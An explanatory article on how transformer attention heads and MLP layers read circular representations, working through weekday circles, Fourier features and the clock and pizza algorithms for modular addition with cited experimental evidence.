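# How attention and MLP layers read and transform circular and curved representations in neural networks

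## Circular and curved representations, and what a layer can do to them

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. The point moves when a quantity in the input changes, such as a weekday, a year or a position in a line of text. In many trained networks it moves along a recognisable curve, such as a circle for weekdays or a helix for numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have found such curves in small networks trained on arithmetic and in large language models.

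A curved representation is only part of a mechanism, because a later layer has to compute something from it. The same circle can be used for quite different computations. The architecture determines which operations that layer can perform, and nearly all language models are transformers.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned in training, and every layer adds its output to it. Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, that is, by multiplying by matrices. One could therefore rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a network with identical behaviour, so the individual coordinates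 have no special meaning. A circle can lie in any plane of this space, and a plot of two randomly chosen coordinates will almost never show it.

A *reader* of a representation is any later component whose output depends on it. The simplest reader is the output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The other readers are attention heads and MLP neurons.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Write x_i for the residual stream at token i. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at token i:

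```
score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j
output(i)   = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j
```

The QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. The difference matters for curves because, with the attention weights held fixed, the OV circuit only applies a linear map and takes an average, while the QK score multiplies the coordinates of one token's vector by those of another's, which no linear map can do. A head also works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and can copy a circle from one token to another without copying most of the rest of the vector.

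An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream plus a bias, the *pre-activation* z = w·x + b, and passes it through a nonlinear function. The ReLU function, max(0, z), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's output vector and adds the products to the stream.

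Many newer models have a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a nonlinearity g, and multiplies the results: g(w·x) × (v·x). Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several versions, including SwiGLU, where g is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Removing g gives a "bilinear" layer, in which each neuron just multiplies the two weighted sums. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, so multiplication is built into the MLPs of many current language models.

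A normalisation step usually comes before each attention or MLP layer to keep the size of the vectors under control. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this step geometrically. RMSNorm, the simpler variant, moves the vector along its own ray onto a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first and then does the same. In two dimensions, RMSNorm takes (3, 4) to about (0.85, 1.13), and the angle stays at 53.1 degrees. A large signal elsewhere in the stream shrinks a circle, but by the same factor in both coordinates. The normalisation step then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Because this multiplication is linear, Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the variable rescaling to consider.

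### Curves and features

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines the curves using the set Z of values a quantity can have and the vector φ(z) that represents each value z. If different values always have different vectors, and a small change in z makes only a small change in φ(z), the points φ(z) form a *representation manifold*. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and a rectangle gives a sheet. Other information in the same text also moves the activation, so researchers average over many prompts or isolate a subspace before plotting.

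A single number can specify a position on a loop, but the loop itself needs at least two dimensions, and the loops in real models take up more. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests a reason. A linear reader can only output a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates. If a network stores a number z along a straight line, linear readers can recover z and little else. If the curve has coordinates z, z² and z³, they can compute any cubic polynomial in z, apart from its constant term. It is a working hypothesis that training favours bent curves for this reason, but the bends themselves are easy to find. The weekday and month circles in the language model Mistral 7B look flat in two dimensions but weave through a third. A good linear fit also doesn't prove that a model stores a number along a straight line. In *When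 Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to predict a character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985) from activations in which the count followed a twisting curve.

Those weekday and month circles come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Much earlier work had assumed that a network stores each concept as a single direction, with a longer step along it meaning more of the concept. Engels and colleagues asked when a feature needs several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. Otherwise the feature is irreducible, which is what *multidimensional feature* means here.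 A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1 under any rotation of the axes, so they aren't independent, since knowing one leaves at most two options for the other. The circle also can't be split into parts that never occur together, because no line in its plane gives projections near zero for most of its points.

Real activations meet these conditions only to a degree, so the researchers scored candidates on both. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into sums of a few learned directions, and grouped directions that pointed similar ways. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, twentieth-century years 15th and months 28th. In each of these groups, the values appeared in order around a circle. The researchers say they do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

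In response to this work, Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that people had been using "linear representation" for two separate claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, and the other is that features add together when they occur together and grow in length as they grow in intensity. Olah considers the second claim the deeper one, and a circle can satisfy it. Scaling each point on the circle up and down gives a ray from the origin, and the rays together form a cone. That agrees with the shape in GPT-2, where the direction of greatest variation corresponded to an intensity that set the circle's radius.

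Olah also asked what would make a circle more than a set of separate directions, and suggested continuity, so that "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had reported something close to this in Mistral 7B, where phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the Monday point towards Tuesday.

Later measurements weaken that result considerably. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences with explicit clock times. The times shifted a weekday's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days stood 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of equal size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. They also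 nudged points all around the ring at an early layer and found that later activations changed least near the seven weekdays and most in the gaps. They conclude that the ring is better understood as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. This may not carry over to colour or temperature, since weekdays are already a discrete concept, but it is a reason not to assume that every point on a smooth curve drawn through seven points has a meaning.

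### What a linear map can do to a circle

Number the weekdays from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. The plainest circular code for day a is

```
c(a) = (cos wa, sin wa),   w = 2π/7
```

which places each day 51.4 degrees further round than the last.

| Day | a | Angle | cos wa | sin wa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
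| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

In general, for a quantity with p possible values, w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of turns the code makes over the full range, and p/k is the *period*, the number of steps in one turn. A pair of directions that hold the cosine and sine at one period is a *Fourier feature*. A network may store a number at several periods at once.

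Now multiply by the rotation matrix

```
R(t) = | cos t   −sin t |
       | sin t    cos t |
```

which turns every vector in the plane through the angle t. Setting t = wb gives R(wb) c(a) = c(a + b), because cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b), with a matching identity for the sine. For b = 2 the matrix takes Tuesday, (0.623, 0.782), to (−0.901, 0.434), which is Thursday. An attention head with R(2w) in its OV circuit could therefore turn any weekday into the day two later. That works because 2 is fixed in the weights. If b is an input too, then cos wb and sin wb are activations, and the formula multiplies one activation by another.

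Any other 2-by-2 matrix is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, a stretch along two perpendicular axes, and another rotation. It turns a circle into an ellipse, or flattens it onto a line if one of the stretch factors is zero. Computing a neuron's pre-activation also flattens the circle onto a line. With weights u, the pre-activation equals |u| cos(wa − φ) plus a constant, where φ is the angle of u. If u points at Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday both give 0.623|u| plus the constant, so later layers can't distinguish the two days using that neuron's output alone.

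A linear map can rotate, stretch and project a circle, but it cannot double angles, an operation that will matter repeatedly. Suppose a matrix L sent every point on the unit circle at angle θ to the point at angle 2θ. The points at θ and θ + 180° are negatives of each other, so L, being linear, must send them to points that are also negatives of each other. But doubling their angles gives 2θ and 2θ + 360°, which are the same point. That point would have to equal its own negative, which is true only of the zero vector, and zero is not on the circle. Adding a constant vector after the multiplication does not help. L would then have to send every point of the circle to zero for opposite points to end up in the same place, and the output would never change.

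No two of the seven weekdays are exactly opposite on the circle, but a linear map still cannot double their angles. On the circle, Tuesday plus Sunday equals 1.247 times Monday, and a linear map must preserve this relation. Doubling moves Tuesday to Wednesday's position and Sunday to Saturday's while leaving Monday in place, and Wednesday plus Saturday equals −0.445 times Monday. Adding a constant to the map does not help, because the corresponding equation for each of the seven days would require a different constant.

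The limit applies to a single flat circle. If the residual stream already holds a second circle at twice the frequency, a linear reader can take the doubled angle from there, because the embedding or an earlier layer has done the doubling. Modell and colleagues describe this as the advantage of bent, higher-dimensional curves. Normalisation does not remove the limit, because rescaling does not change the angle.

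A layer that multiplies coordinates can double a point's angle on the circle. The doubled point for (x, y) is (x² − y², 2xy), and a bilinear MLP can compute both terms exactly. For example, it can map Tuesday to (−0.223, 0.975), which is Wednesday's position at 102.9 degrees. ReLU neurons don't multiply their inputs, but a pair of them can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, which has the same value at opposite points. A linear function of x has this property only if its weight on x is zero. The |x| example doesn't establish how well a full ReLU layer can approximate angle doubling.

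### Finding a shape and testing its use

Researchers usually find the curves with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in a cloud of activations and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each one. A plot of two or three of these directions often shows the circle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) stresses that this picture depends on a choice of units, because PCA relies on a notion of length and angle. Stretching one axis can change which directions come first, and it turns the circle into an ellipse. Another linear map could undo the stretch without loss, so a loop's exact roundness matters less than its usability by the component reading it.

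PCA does not show whether a model uses the structure it finds. Activation patching tests this by changing activations and observing the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Patching a correct activation into a failing run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a wrong one into a working run tests whether the correct one was necessary. These tests can give different results. If the answer needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. The findings hold only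 for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

The natural test for a circle is to patch only the subspace that contains it, instead of the whole activation. Engels and colleagues used prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", which Mistral 7B answered correctly in 31 of 49 cases and Llama 3 8B in 29. On the equivalent task with months, the models were correct in 125 and 143 of 144 cases, respectively. The team fitted a plane in which the activation for each day was close to c(a), moved the point to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the plane with the average activation. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer. They then placed the point at radii from 0 to 2 and at 100 angles, including positions that no real prompt produces. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

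Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start by hypothesizing a small algorithm with named variables. DAS rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates for those from another input, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Researchers measure it on fresh examples and keep the network's weights frozen throughout (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

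Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for the rotation with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and its output is positive only if both inputs are 1. If the first hidden neuron held the first input, then on the input (0, 1), replacing that neuron's value with its value for (1, 1) should make the output positive. The output is instead −0.26, because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives an output of 0.08, which is positive, as the algorithm predicts. For a circular code, the subspace would have two dimensions, and a high IIA would show that the subspace encodes the variable and that the output depends on it.

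Replacing Monday's point with Tuesday's tests which day the later layers receive, but not how they compute the answer from it. Any mechanism that gets the right answer from a day will pass, whatever arithmetic it uses. The presence of a circle is even weaker evidence. GPT-2 has clear weekday and month circles, yet it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about what guessing would give. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained a circle of months without a language model by running PCA on a record of which month names appear in the same stretches of Wikipedia text. Months close together in the year tend to appear together, and compressing those correlations into two dimensions is enough to arrange the months in a ring.

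Once we know the shape of a representation, an explanation of how the network uses it must at least identify the component that reads the shape and the operation that component applies. It must also include evidence that would have been different under another operation. Modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces and calendars, is the standard test case because a network can add two positions on a circle in more than one way.

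## The clock algorithm: adding angles by multiplying coordinates

Modular addition is addition that wraps round. For a modulus p and whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clock time uses p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and several later studies reuse their setup. The input has three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons, with no normalisation. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own learned embedding, so nothing in the input marks 5 as the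 successor of 4, and the network must learn any circular arrangement of the numbers during training.

The team trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. A memorised table couldn't give correct answers for thousands of unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a general method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), who trained similar networks on p = 59, named this method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

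### From two angles to an answer

The embedding places a and b on the circular code of the previous section, at the angles wa and wb, with w = 2πk/p. Since b is now an input, no fixed rotation can add its angle, and the network has to build the point for a + b from products of coordinates:

```
cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
```

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). For their sum, the first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The algorithm needs no separate step to wrap around past 12, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same point.

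To choose an answer, the output layer takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate c:

```
logit(c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc
         = cos w(a+b−c)
```

This step is linear because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights. In the example, 1 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 o'clock score 0.866, 4 o'clock scores 0, and 7 o'clock, directly opposite, scores −1. In an ideal clock, the correct answer always scores 1, so the network's confidence is the same for every pair of inputs.

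With 113 candidates, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 steps at that frequency make almost one full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The mod-113 network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer gets the maximum score from all of them. If the five are weighted equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals only about 1.4.

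### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size across the 113 number embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The same five appear in the output weights. The MLP's output matrix and the final output layer combine into a single map from neurons to logits, and ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce that map with an error below 0.55% of its size.

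If the network runs the clock algorithm, the MLP's activations along these ten directions should follow cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb. The minus sign is what the cosine of the sum a + b requires, since a plus sign would give the cosine of the difference a − b. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five terms cos w(a+b−c) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

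The team also ran ablations, which remove part of a computation and measure the damage. They measured it by the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before any ablation. Keeping only the ten directions of MLP activity halved it, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly raised the loss, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it. The network therefore depends on these waves, and the rest of its activity is mostly noise.

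Four more networks with different random starting weights showed the same pattern, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. In a larger replication, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained transformers on two "languages" with separate tokens for the same numbers. The tasks were addition, subtraction and, in one condition, finding the larger of two numbers. Removing the main Fourier directions cut accuracy by at least 0.961, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all 100 networks they analysed.

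This is strong evidence that the inputs are represented as circles and that the MLP outputs the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which determine the answer. It is weaker evidence about the multiplication in between, because the ten projections come after both the attention heads and the ReLU neurons have acted.

### Where the product comes from

An attention head can multiply because it scales a value vector by an attention weight, and the two factors can depend on different tokens. In the mod-113 network, the heads that matter attend from the equals sign. That token is the same in every problem, so the attention score for a number depends only on that number. The equals sign receives at most 0.4% of the attention on average, so the weights on a and b sum to almost exactly 1, and a higher score for a lowers the weight on b. The weight on b, which therefore depends on a, multiplies a value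 vector that depends on b.

A simplified version of the weights in that network is

```
weight on a = 0.5 − 0.25 (cos wa − cos wb)
weight on b = 0.5 + 0.25 (cos wa − cos wb)
```

Take b = 3 on the 12-hour clock, and suppose the value vectors are the circle points themselves, so that b contributes a multiple of (0, 1). If a is 10, then cos wa is 0.5 and the head contributes 0.625 × (0, 1) from b. If a is 4, then cos wa is −0.5 and the contribution falls to 0.375 × (0, 1). Adding the contributions of both tokens gives the second coordinate of the head's output:

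```
0.5 (sin wa + sin wb)
+ 0.25 sin w(a+b)
− 0.25 (sin wa cos wa + sin wb cos wb)
```

The middle line is one of the two coordinates that the clock needs. The terms in the other lines are by-products that each depend on only one input. The first coordinate of the output is less useful because it contains cos wa cos wb but not sin wa sin wb, since the attention weights in this example contain no sine. One such head therefore supplies only one coordinate of the summed point, and another head or the MLP has to supply the other.

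The real attention weights had nearly this form, with a sine component added. For each head, a formula with one frequency explained about 98% or 99% of the variance. Replacing the nonlinear softmax with a linear function slightly improved the loss, so the approximation above is fair.

Only two of the four heads multiply like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical OV circuits. Their products cancel, and together they pass on an enlarged copy of the input circles. No head multiplies frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so their products must come from the MLP. A ReLU neuron can create them from a sum of a-terms and b-terms, because its output is a nonlinear function of that sum.

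Nanda and colleagues attribute the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to attention, whose ability to multiply they call crucial to the clock. They compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention weights they held constant, which makes the attention layer linear. The constant-attention network they examined used a different method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Constant weights do prevent attention from multiplying, but the details of the mod-113 network fit Nanda and colleagues' account better. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that trained networks form the clock's circle of sums at the MLP's input.

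In some networks, attention does none of the multiplying. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, as in "b = 17" followed by "b + 19". Its attention heads located the two numbers, and the MLP received almost exactly the sum of their OV outputs. When the researchers computed this sum for every pair of numbers and passed it through only the MLP and output layer, 99.94% of the answers were correct, so the MLP had to supply all the nonlinearity.

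### Products before the MLP in an image generator

A diffusion model shows the opposite division of labour. Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), the letters A to W stand for 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. For example, B and W stand for 1 and 22, so the correct drawing is A.

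In the simplest version, each letter had one fixed picture, and each picture was a single token. The noisy token that would become the answer attended to the two inputs, much as the equals sign does in the text version. Both the attention weights and the value vectors varied with the inputs mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Products such as cos wa sin wb dominated the MLP's pre-activations, and terms that depended on only one input had largely disappeared. When the researchers projected the pre-activations onto directions associated with the correct picture, they recovered both angle-addition identities at all four frequencies. These identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance.

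These products exist before the MLP applies its nonlinearity, which suggests that attention produces them, taking one factor from the attention weights and the other from the values. The mod-113 measurements could not separate the two layers' contributions in this way. But Kim and colleagues support this circuit with Fourier projections and report no ablation of its frequencies, so the evidence that the model needs these products is weaker.

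With 256 different handwritten pictures per letter, the same architecture failed to generalise, and making it wider did not help. Adding an MLP before the attention layer raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 94%. The MLP grouped different pictures of the same letter into clusters, and the attention keys then arranged the letters in a ring, which provided the angles that attention needs in order to combine them.

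### Multiplication on a relabelled clock

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced an apparent difference between how networks compute modular multiplication and modular addition to the order in which the analysis lists the numbers. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had reported that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, whereas addition needs only a few.

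For any prime p, the powers of some number g run through every nonzero remainder modulo p. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent in this list, so 4 has logarithm 4 and 5 has logarithm 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, which wrap round after p − 1 steps. For 4 × 5 modulo 7, the logarithms add to 9, which wraps round to 3, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7. This matches direct multiplication, since 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. If a network places the six numbers around a circle in the order of their logarithms, 60 degrees apart, it can multiply them by adding angles. In this example, 240 + 300 = 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 6.

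Nguyen trained the same one-layer architecture on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero, which has no logarithm. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's spectrum was nearly flat. With the numbers sorted by their logarithm to base 3, it had four peaks, at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. The spectrum's Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 as the spread becomes more concentrated, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. In logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had over 85% of their Fourier energy at a single frequency, compared with none in numerical order.

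One of the four peaks, at frequency 56, is a code with only two positions. There are 112 nonzero numbers, so each step in the logarithm moves this code half a turn. The two positions correspond to even and odd logarithms, which a single direction is enough to represent. The other three frequencies give ordinary circular codes, and the clock's identities apply to them with logarithms in place of the numbers.

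The relabelling is mathematically exact, and the sparse spectrum is good evidence that the network learned it. Similar spectra appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of runs with different random starts for the prime 113. The evidence for the steps after the embedding is weaker. Nguyen shows that neuron activations form stripes along which the sum of the two logarithms is constant, as expected under the clock algorithm, but reports no ablations and does not measure how the multiplication is divided between attention and the MLP.

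## The pizza algorithm: averaging two points and doubling the angle

A transformer can learn modular addition even if its attention heads never multiply anything. Zhong and colleagues call their constant-attention network, trained on addition modulo 59, Model A, and they call a similar network with ordinary attention Model B. Model A is the pizza network and Model B is the clock, although one sentence of their paper swaps the names. Model A's attention layer can only apply a linear map to the vectors for a and b and add the results. The network still answered every problem correctly, and it placed the numbers on circles as Model B did.

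The MLP in Model A therefore receives the sum of two points on a circle. This sum is twice their midpoint, and the next layer's weights can absorb the factor of two. The midpoint usually lies inside the circle, so the network cannot read the answer from a position on the circle, as one would on a clock.

### Where the midpoint lies

Write s = w(a+b)/2 for half the summed angle and d = w(a−b)/2 for half the difference, so that wa = s + d and wb = s − d. The angle-addition identity gives

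```
cos(s + d) = cos s cos d − sin s sin d
cos(s − d) = cos s cos d + sin s sin d
```

Adding the two lines cancels the sine products and leaves 2 cos s cos d. The same steps for the sines leave 2 sin s cos d. Halving both gives the midpoint:

```
m = cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

The sum a + b determines a line through the centre of the circle, at half the summed angle, and the midpoint always lies on this line. The difference a − b determines the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is 1 when the inputs are equal and shrinks as they move apart on the circle.

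For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the two points are again (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which is 0.259 from the centre in the direction of 15 degrees. Half the sum of the two angles is 195 degrees, and the midpoint lies in the opposite direction because cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative here. Doubling either angle gives the position of the answer, 1 o'clock, because twice 15 is 30 degrees and twice 195 is 390 degrees, which is the same position.

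The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. For example, the midpoint of 12 and 1 is at 15 degrees, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. Twelve answers give twelve lines, and the points closest to each line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the centre. The slices divide the disc like a pizza, which gives the algorithm its name. To answer correctly, the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

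### Doubling the angle with absolute values

Doubling the midpoint's angle solves both problems. It turns half the summed angle into the full sum, and it maps opposite directions to the same angle. For example, 15° doubles to 30°, and 195° doubles to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. A linear map cannot do this. Model A's ReLU neurons do not multiply, but pairs of them can compute absolute values, which are a close enough substitute.

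For a point at angle t on the unit circle, the coordinate that the network needs is cos 2t, which factorises:

```
cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t
       = (|cos t| − |sin t|) × (|cos t| + |sin t|)
```

The second factor always lies between 1 and 1.414. If the network leaves it out, the remaining |cos t| − |sin t| has the right sign everywhere, equals zero at the right angles, and is at most 29% too small. Zhong and colleagues use this approximation in their example of the algorithm. The other coordinate, sin 2t, is the same function with the axes turned by 45 degrees. For a midpoint (x, y) at distance r from the centre and angle t, the two outputs are

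```
α = |x| − |y|                   ≈ r cos 2t
β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2    ≈ r sin 2t
```

For 10 + 3, α is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183 and β is (0.317 − 0.183)/1.414 = 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at 27.4 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1 o'clock.

| Sum | Midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction | (α, β) | Angle of (α, β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | (0.933, 0.250) | 0.966 | 15° | (0.683, 0.354) | 27.4° |
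| 5 + 8 | (−0.683, −0.183) | 0.707 | 195° | (0.500, 0.259) | 27.4° |
| 10 + 3 | (0.250, 0.067) | 0.259 | 15° | (0.183, 0.095) | 27.4° |
| 10 + 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | (0, 0) | none |

The angle is 2.6 degrees short of the exact 30. Over all possible midpoints, the error never exceeds 3.2 degrees, which is too small to change the answer when the hours are 30 degrees apart. But modulo 59, neighbouring answers on a circle are only 6.1 degrees apart, so an error of 3.2 degrees can produce a neighbouring answer instead. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated combination of neurons than these four absolute values.

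As in the clock algorithm, the output layer then takes the dot product with the point for each candidate c:

```
logit(c) = α cos wc + β sin wc
         ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c)
```

This is the clock's formula multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 + 3, the correct answer scores 0.206 and its closest rival, 12 o'clock, scores 0.183. For 12 + 1, which has the same answer, they score 0.768 and 0.683, so the lead is almost four times as large. An ideal clock has the same lead for every pair.

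A network could also skip the doubling and test each candidate directly, by projecting the midpoint onto the line at angle wc/2 and taking the absolute value. The correct answer would again score highest. Zhong and colleagues say trained networks do not commonly do this. The direct test would take a separate absolute value for each of the 59 candidates at every frequency, while α and β need only four.

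ReLU is the average of the identity function and the absolute value, since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, and replacing the activation function in a trained network shows that the absolute value is the essential part. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network that adds the vectors for two numbers modulo 23 before its only nonlinear layer. They then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² and z⁴, which all give the same value for z and −z. It fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers, with z and z³, which change sign. Squaring can replace the absolute value because both remove the difference between a midpoint and its opposite.

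### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The last row of the table shows a failure that no choice of output weights can repair. On the clock, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, at 300 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoints of 9 and 3 and of 11 and 5 are also the centre, although the three sums have different answers (2, 12 and 4). The MLP receives the same zero vector in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues call such antipodal pairs the algorithm's Achilles' heel.

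With an odd modulus, no two points on the circle are exactly opposite. Modulo 59, even the midpoints nearest the centre are 0.027 away from it, so with exact arithmetic the correct answer would still score slightly higher than the others. In a trained network, small errors in the weights easily outweigh this difference.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined these midpoints inside the pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They ran PCA on the pre-activations of all the neurons tuned to frequency 17. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points for all pairs of inputs filled a disc, as midpoints should. The neurons were barely active for pairs near the disc's centre. This is direct evidence that the MLP receives sums of points, but it does not distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm, because the published clock network has the same kind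 of disc.

### Evidence from the logits of Model A

The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| makes the correct answer's logit in the pizza algorithm depend visibly on a − b. Zhong and colleagues arranged this logit for every pair of inputs in a grid, with a − b along one side and a + b along the other. In Model A, the logits were roughly the same for all pairs with equal a − b and varied strongly as a − b changed. Model B showed no such pattern.

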